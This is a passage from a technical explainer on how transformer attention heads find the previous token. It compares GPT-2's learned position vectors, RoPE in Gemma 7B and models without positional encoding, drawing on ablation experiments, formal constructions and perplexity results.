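Previous-token heads also occur in models without sinusoidal encodings, such as GPT-2, which learns its position vectors, and Gemma 7B, which uses RoPE. These heads could still rely on the one-step rotation that works for sinusoids, and Gemma 7B comes fairly close to doing so. GPT-2 small seems to find the previous token in another way, which works only because of the causal mask.

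### GPT-2's learned position vectors

GPT-2 small learns a position vector for each of the 1,024 places in its context. These vectors form a helix along the three directions in which they vary most, as in the two-layer model described earlier. To test informally whether the model's previous-token heads read these vectors directly, one researcher divided the positions into groups of ten and replaced each vector with its group's average. A head that compared these vectors could no longer tell t − 1 from t − 2 within a group.

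The three main previous-token heads (layer 2, head 2; layer 3, head 3; and layer 4, head 11) attended almost exactly as before. The model still completed prompts that depended on word order with more than 99 per cent confidence. Its performance began to break down only with groups of about 50 to 100.

The missing detail can come from the causal mask. Suppose that one coordinate of the position vector is the position's number. After the averaging, positions 21 to 30 all contain 25.5. A head that spreads its attention evenly outputs the average of this coordinate over all the tokens so far, which is 11.2 at position 21, 11.9 at position 22 and 15.5 at position 30. The outputs differ even though the ten positions have identical inputs, because each position averages over one more token than the position before it. The running average also changes with every token when the position vectors lie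 along a helix.

The researcher proposed a mechanism with three stages:

1. Some heads in the earliest layers attend roughly evenly to all the tokens so far, and their outputs add new position information to the residual stream.
2. Several heads in layers 1 to 3 use this information to give later positions higher scores. They also give a low score to any token that matches the current one. The mask excludes the future tokens and the low score excludes the current token, so the previous token is the latest one left.
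3. Layer 4, head 11 combines the signals that at least six of these heads leave in the stream, and attends to the previous token much more precisely than any of them.

To isolate the position information at a given layer, the researcher ran prompts that repeated one token 1,024 times and subtracted the average vector. By layer 2, this information also forms a helix, which lies in nearly the same three dimensions as the learned vectors (the angles between the two spaces are 8 to 10 degrees) but has quite a different shape. Averaging this second helix in groups of ten just before layer 2 badly damaged head 2 of that layer, while doing so just before layer 4 had little effect on head 11 there. This is good evidence that the middle heads read positions from the residual stream and that head 11 mostly reads something else.

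The attention scores before the mask and softmax also differ between the two stages. In layer 2, head 2, the scores rise towards later positions, including future ones, except for a dip at the current token. In head 11, the scores peak clearly at offset 1.

When positions turn slowly, scores that rise along the text separate neighbouring tokens better than scores that peak at the previous token. Take a pair of coordinates that turns by 0.1 radians per token. If the scores peak at the previous token, it scores 1 − cos 0.1, or 0.005, higher than the token before it. If the scores rise as the sine of the angle does, the difference is 0.099, about twenty times as large. The head can then tolerate more interference from token content, which is the advantage the researcher suggests. Rising scores come from the antisymmetric part of W in the earlier split, with its sign reversed, and without a mask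 they would make the head attend to later tokens.

### Testing the GPT-2 mechanism

If this mechanism is right, head 11 should be less precise where the same token occurs twice in a row, as in "had had", because the suppression then affects the previous token too. It is less precise there, presumably because the heads it depends on give it a weaker signal. Repeated tokens would not affect a head that simply shifted positions by one step.

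The researcher also prevented every fifth position from attending to its predecessor in layers 0 to 3, while leaving the learned position vectors intact. This disrupted head 11's pattern, so head 11 needs earlier layers to have read from the previous position. But the intervention removes both the previous token's contribution to the even averages and whatever the middle heads copy from it, and we can't tell which loss disrupts the pattern.

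The second helix may have another source. *A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (2026) measures how leaving out the position vector changes the residual stream after the first layer's MLP. The change is similar across tokens, and one fixed vector per position matches it with a median cosine similarity above 0.82 at every position. The first MLP therefore rewrites the learned position vector, which could account for much of the difference between the two helices.

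An MLP processes each position separately, so it can't distinguish positions with the same vector. When the learned vectors are averaged in groups, information about position within a group has to come through attention and the mask. I think the averaging experiment shows that the mask can supply enough information for these heads, but it doesn't show how much of that information they use when the learned vectors are intact.

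A last test examined what head 11 is for. Given a prompt that led it to repeat an earlier phrase, GPT-2 small gave "turtle" a 99 per cent probability after "ninja". The researcher changed head 11's attention so that "pirate", instead of "turtle", attended to "ninja", and doubled the head's output. The model then gave "pirate" 65 per cent and "turtle" 26 per cent. This would be expected if induction heads use head 11's output to find the token that followed "ninja". Changing the attention without doubling the output hardly affected the probabilities. The researcher guesses that later layers also use the less precise previous-token heads, which still pointed to "turtle".

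All of this comes from one researcher's informal study of one model, and most of the evidence is plots of attention on individual prompts. I think the most convincing evidence is that averaging before layer 2 has a different effect from averaging before layer 4. It would be easy to repeat this comparison on many prompts and record the average attention weight at offset 1 each time.

### How RoPE turns the query and the key

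RoPE rotates the queries and keys in every layer instead of adding a position vector to the residual stream. It divides the query at position t and the key at position s into pairs of numbers, then rotates each pair by an angle proportional to t for the query and s for the key. The research group EleutherAI, which published an early explanation of RoPE in 2021, points out that sinusoidal encodings add a sine or cosine to each coordinate, while RoPE multiplies and mixes the two coordinates of a pair.

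For one pair with frequency ω, let φ be the angle from the query to the key before any rotation. RoPE turns the query by ωt and the key by ωs, so the angle between them becomes φ − ω(t − s). With d = t − s, the pair contributes

(length of query) × (length of key) × cos(φ − ωd)

to the score. This is largest when φ = ωd. If φ equals ω in every pair, all the cosines reach 1 together at offset 1, and the head attends to the previous token.

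Barbero and colleagues build a previous-token head by giving every token the same key and making every query that key rotated back by one step, before RoPE is applied. RoPE then rotates the query at position 8 forward by eight steps, for a total of seven, which matches the key at position 7. If every coordinate pair has length 1, the score at offset d is the sum of cos(ω(d − 1)) over the pairs, the same formula that the shift matrix gives for sinusoids. As the vectors get longer, the weight on the previous token approaches 1 at every position up to any fixed sequence length, so RoPE meets their strict definition of a head that can learn the pattern.

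As with sinusoids, the construction works equally well for offsets other than 1. For any nonzero query and any distance, some key gives that distance the highest score.

### Why the construction needs a constant

A real head computes each key from the token's vector. To give every token the same key, it needs some component of the stream that has the same value at every token, as Wendler (2025) finds by building the head by hand in *Notes on rotary positional embeddings (RoPE)*. If the first number in every x_t is 1, the key matrix can use that number and ignore the rest. The query matrix does the same and also applies the one-step rotation.

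RoPE supplies a rotation, but a previous-token head also needs token vectors to share a constant component for it to rotate. Suppose that two tokens have exactly opposite vectors, x and −x, and so share no such component. The key matrix is linear, so their keys are also opposite, and so are their scores for any query at the same position. If a query scores one token at +5 one place back, it scores the other at −5 there, so no choice of matrices can give both high scores as previous tokens. Added encodings avoid this problem because p_t is a part of the vector that doesn't depend on the token.

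Wendler suggests that the constant could be built into the model or that earlier layers could learn to produce it. The first layer has no earlier layers, so a head there would have to get the constant from a bias or from the embeddings, for example from an average that all the token vectors share.

The gain α determines how sharply such a head attends to the previous token. With 64 numbers per key and the standard frequencies, the previous token's score is 1.08α higher than each of its neighbours' scores before the usual division by 8. Each neighbour gets about a quarter of the previous token's weight at α = 10, and about a millionth at α = 100. Wendler remarks that real previous-token heads usually look like the version with α = 100. He also suggests searching for them by checking the rank of each head's query and key matrices. If a head's queries and keys depend on a single constant, both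 matrices should have rank one, so each reads only one direction of the stream. He lists this search as an experiment and gives no result.

### Gemma 7B's positional heads

Each head in Gemma 7B has 128 pairs, with frequencies from 1 radian per token down to about 1/10,000. A pair can contribute at most the product of its query length and key length to the score, so a head can use only the long pairs. Barbero and colleagues measured these lengths on ten Shakespeare quotations. The slow pairs were much longer on average in every layer, though the first and last layers also made some use of the fast ones.

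In the first layer, the two positional heads mentioned earlier, head 5 (current token) and head 8 (previous token), stood out for using the fastest pairs. A head in the last layer that attends to the current token also relies mostly on them, as does one in the last layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Barbero and colleagues report that looking for heavy use of the fastest pairs was a remarkably consistent way to find positional heads. This is expected from the arithmetic for sinusoids, where the fastest eighth of the pairs supplied 90 per cent of the margin.

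Engineers often adapt a RoPE model to longer texts by lowering its slow frequencies and leaving the fast ones almost unchanged. In *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings*, Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues (2025) found that this preserved the average attention of positional heads, while heads that match content shifted their attention between distant tokens. This check doesn't rely on measuring lengths.

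Barbero and colleagues tested whether head 8 had learned their construction by comparing its scores with the largest score possible for vectors of the same length. The score reaches this maximum when the query and key point in the same direction after rotation. The table gives the scores for the first seven tokens after the opening marker.

| Token | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
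| Largest possible | 76.5 | 79.1 | 102.4 | 61.3 | 54.5 | 56.6 | 57.2 |
| Previous token | 31.0 | 35.3 | 18.9 | 19.7 | 19.0 | 17.5 | 13.7 |
| Current token | 3.3 | 5.2 | −1.5 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |

The previous token reaches between 18 and 45 per cent of the maximum. Two random 256-dimensional vectors would typically reach about 6 per cent, positive or negative, so the alignment is real but well short of the construction. Head 5, which needs no rotation, reaches 70 to 80 per cent on the current token. The shortfall makes no practical difference to the head, because even at token 7, where the previous token's lead is smallest, the previous token gets about 40,000 times as much weight as the current token.

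Barbero and colleagues call the learned solution strikingly similar to their own construction, which seems a little overstated for head 8. In their construction, the current token would score at least 54 per cent as much as the previous one, because no pair of dimensions rotates by more than 1 radian per position and cos 1 is 0.54. In the table, the current token never scores more than 25 per cent as much as the previous one. The slow pairs may be lowering all the scores by a similar amount, which would have little effect on the softmax, or the head may also suppress the current token.

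The apostrophe head from the first section shows that Gemma 7B can produce nearly constant queries and keys. In one slow pair, which turns by about 0.0002 radians per token, every token except the opening marker has a query close to (−4.1, 11.3) and a key close to (11.2, −3.5). Their dot product is −85.5, which lowers the score of every ordinary token. The marker's key is about (−2.5, 1.3), and its dot product with the same query is +24.9, so the head attends to the marker by default. The fast pairs then raise the score of an apostrophe one place back. The final score is about 7 for such an apostrophe, about 2 for the marker, and less than 0 for nearly everything else, so the apostrophe gets roughly 150 times the marker's weight.

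### Whether RoPE favours nearby tokens

"RoFormer", which introduced RoPE, lists the decay of attention with distance as one of the encoding's advantages. This would support the second premise, since a head would then start out with a preference for nearby tokens. Barbero and colleagues show that the decay depends on the special assumption that the query and key already point the same way before the rotation. In that case φ = 0 in every pair, and the score is a sum of cosines that peaks at offset 0 and at first falls with distance.

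For random queries and keys, the expected score is zero at every distance, since rotating a random vector gives another random vector. In simulations, Barbero and colleagues saw scores decay with distance when every entry of every query and key was 1. They saw no decay when the entries were random, and no clear decay when they used the same random query and key at every position. An untrained RoPE head therefore has no average preference for the previous token or for nearby tokens. The same was true of heads using sinusoidal encodings with independent random query and key matrices.

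RoPE may still make the pattern faster to learn. Gelberg and colleagues defined a measure of how much more attention a head gives to the previous token than to the other tokens available to it. They computed how strongly this measure responds to small changes in an untrained model's weights. The response was larger with RoPE than without positional encoding in every layer, and the gap widened in deeper layers. This calculation leaves out the loss, so it indicates how quickly training could create a previous-token head if having one lowered the loss, but not whether training would create one.

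Gelberg and colleagues' explanation is that an untrained model's token embeddings are small random vectors and so nearly the same. If they were exactly the same and the model had no positional encoding, every head in every layer would attend evenly, and the query and key matrices would receive no gradient. They prove that when the embeddings differ slightly, both the preference for any position and its gradient stay small in every layer, however long the text is. With RoPE, changing the query or key matrix can change the attention pattern even when the tokens are identical.

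### What one head cannot do without positions

With NoPE, a first-layer head sees only which tokens are present. Barbero and colleagues prove that it cannot form the pattern by considering a text that consists of the opening marker and the same token twice. At position 3, the tokens at positions 2 and 3 have identical keys and get equal scores, so the weight on the previous token is

α(3,2) = 1 / (2 + e^(a(3,1) − a(3,2)))

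The exponential is always positive, so this is less than one half, but the definition requires weights arbitrarily close to 1. The same example rules out a head that always attends to the current token.

The limitation also applies when the tokens are all different. If n different tokens before the current one are rearranged in every possible order, each keeps the same weight, because nothing the head uses has changed. Each is also the previous token equally often, so on average the previous token gets at most 1/n of the attention, or about 2 per cent with 49 earlier tokens. On ordinary text, a head could do better by learning which words tend to appear next to each other, but it would then be responding to content.

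Barbero and colleagues' proof covers a head in isolation, and they make no claim about stacks of layers. The proof applies to Gemma 7B's head 8 because that head is in the first layer, with no other layers before it.

### Recovering positions from the causal mask

Later layers can do more, because the mask makes the first layer's outputs depend on position. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* (2023) proves this with a construction in which a first-layer head attends evenly to all visible tokens and copies a 1 from the opening marker and a 0 from everything else. The head's output at position t is 1/t, which the layer's MLP can convert into t. In a later layer, the query at position t can then contain 1 and −t, and the key at position s can contain s and 1, which gives the score s − t.

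That score depends only on the offset, but it is highest at the current token. To get a previous-token head, the MLP also has to write s², which the proof allows, since its MLP can compute any function of the position. With the query (2(t − 1), −1) and the key (s, s²), the score is

2(t − 1)s − s² = (t − 1)² − (t − 1 − s)²

At position 5, the scores for positions 1 to 5 are 7, 12, 15, 16 and 15, so the previous token leads by 1, and a larger gain can make the head arbitrarily sharp. Two layers and an opening marker are therefore enough in principle. This doesn't contradict the proof by Barbero and colleagues. In their example, the marker makes up half of the even average at position 2 and a third at position 3, so a second layer can tell the two identical tokens apart. If all the tokens are identical, with no distinct marker at the start, every position has the same representation at every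 layer, so adding layers doesn't help.

This construction may be hard to learn. Barbero and colleagues regard its reliance on an MLP that can approximate any function as a practical limitation. *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024) also notes that a value of 1/t gives a model a weaker positional signal than added position vectors do. The value changes by 0.011 between positions 9 and 10, but by only 0.000001 between positions 999 and 1,000. An MLP would have to magnify that difference enormously to support a previous-token head late in a long text.

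The mask provides other cues too. *Latent Positional Information is in the Self-Attention Variance of Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that a small trained network can recover positions even from a randomly initialised, frozen transformer with random input vectors, and does so more accurately from deeper layers. The paper attributes this to variance, which falls along the text because averages over more tokens vary less. *Position Information Emerges in Causal Transformers Without Positional Encodings* reports, however, that in trained models the length of the vectors often no longer falls steadily with position and can even rise in the last layer. The similarity between neighbouring positions, described earlier, orders the positions more reliably.

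### Trained models without positional encodings

Trained NoPE language models recover positions. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained a small network on each layer of a 1.3-billion-parameter model to predict each token's position in the text. The predictions were no better than chance at the bottom of the model, but they were informative within four layers and, by the middle layers, about as accurate as for a model with learned position vectors. They became less accurate further along in the text, as would be expected from a cue like 1/t.

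The model also uses this information. When Haviv and colleagues shuffled the tokens before the one to be predicted, the average loss rose from about 4 to about 11. They also compared causal models with masked models such as BERT, which have no causal mask, and the table gives the perplexities. ALiBi is an encoding that lowers each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens.

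| Encoding | Causal, 125 million parameters | Causal, 1.3 billion parameters | Masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.15 | 13.10 | 147.18 |
| Learned | 22.04 | 13.05 | 4.06 |
| Sinusoidal | 21.49 | 12.93 | 4.07 |
| ALiBi | 19.94 | 12.51 | 4.00 |

Causal models do almost as well without positional encodings as with them, but a model with neither positional encodings nor a causal mask fails completely. ALiBi, which makes heads prefer nearby tokens from the start, gives the best results in every column. This fits the idea that a built-in preference for nearby tokens helps language models. However, ALiBi favours the current token over the previous one, so it doesn't produce a previous-token head on its own.

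Predicting the absolute position from a layer's output is easier than attending exactly one step back, so these results don't establish that NoPE models have previous-token heads. Comparisons of attention patterns provide slightly stronger evidence. *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers* matched the heads of a trained NoPE model with the most similar heads of models that used other encodings. The NoPE heads were most similar to those of the model with the encoding from Google's T5, which learns one number for each range of distances and adds it to the attention score. They were least similar to the heads of models with RoPE or added position vectors. A NoPE model therefore seems to learn attention that depends on distance, but the comparison doesn't isolate attention to the previous token.

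The best indirect evidence comes from GPT-2 small, whose previous-token heads still attend to the right token when its position vectors are averaged in groups of ten, so that each group shares one vector. But GPT-2 learned those heads with a separate vector for each position, and a model trained without separate vectors might not learn the same solution.

NoPE matters in practice again because some recent models combine it with other layers. Kimi K3, for example, alternates NoPE attention over the whole text with a form of linear attention, which compresses earlier tokens into a fixed-size memory. According to *How Local Mixing Encodes Relative Position in Global NoPE Attention* (2026), the NoPE layers in such hybrids get information about relative position from the surrounding layers, and their attention scores favour recent tokens.

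For example, a local layer might give each position the average of the last four tokens. The vectors at t and t − 1 then share three of their four tokens, those at t and t − 2 share two, and those at t and t − 4 share none. A later head that matches similar vectors will attend more to recent tokens, but it will again attend most to the current token, so a previous-token head needs a further step here too.

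### Why perplexity does not isolate these heads

Barbero and colleagues trained Gemma models with 2 billion parameters from scratch, on Wikipedia and on a collection of instruction data called FlanV2. They varied which of the pairs RoPE rotated and left the others without any positional encoding. These are the perplexities on held-out text:

| Pairs that RoPE rotates | Wikipedia | FlanV2 |
|---|---|---|
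| None (NoPE) | 4.86 | 6.64 |
| Fastest quarter | 4.53 | 6.51 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.46 | 6.47 |
| Fastest three quarters | 4.44 | 6.44 |
| All (ordinary RoPE) | 4.46 | 6.44 |

The gap between 4.86 and 4.46 may not be due only to previous-token heads, which the first layer can form with RoPE but not with NoPE. Removing RoPE changes every head in every layer, including those that attend to a window of tokens or look for content at a certain distance. It also slows the learning of any positional pattern, and these models trained for only 10,000 steps.

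The third row of the table makes it even harder to attribute RoPE's advantage to previous-token heads. With the fastest quarter of the pairs unrotated, the fastest remaining pair turns by only 0.1 radians per token. It adds 0.005 to the previous token's lead over its neighbours, compared with 0.46 for the fastest pair in ordinary RoPE. If RoPE's advantage came mainly from sharp heads like Gemma 7B's head 8, this model should have lost much of it, but it lost nothing on Wikipedia and very little on FlanV2. The model may have formed previous-token heads in another way, for instance by using larger weights or by suppressing the current token, as GPT-2 small seems to do. It may also have predicted equally well without them. Distinguishing these possibilities would require inspecting the heads, because perplexity is not enough.

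The gap between NoPE and other models also varies considerably between studies. On Wikipedia, the RoPE model of Barbero and colleagues gives the correct token about 1.09 times as much probability as their NoPE model does, on a geometric average. For the larger causal models of Haviv and colleagues, the factor is only 1.004 with learned vectors and 1.013 with sinusoids.

Gelberg and colleagues trained a model with RoPE for 14,000 steps, removed RoPE, and continued training for 2,000 steps. The model's perplexity matched that of a model that had used RoPE for all 16,000 steps and was lower than that of a model that had never used it. Explicit positions evidently helped the model to learn, and after a short adjustment it could predict equally well without them. Measuring the average attention weight at offset 1 before and after the removal would show whether previous-token heads that formed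 with RoPE can still attend to the previous token with only the causal mask, and this would require no new training.
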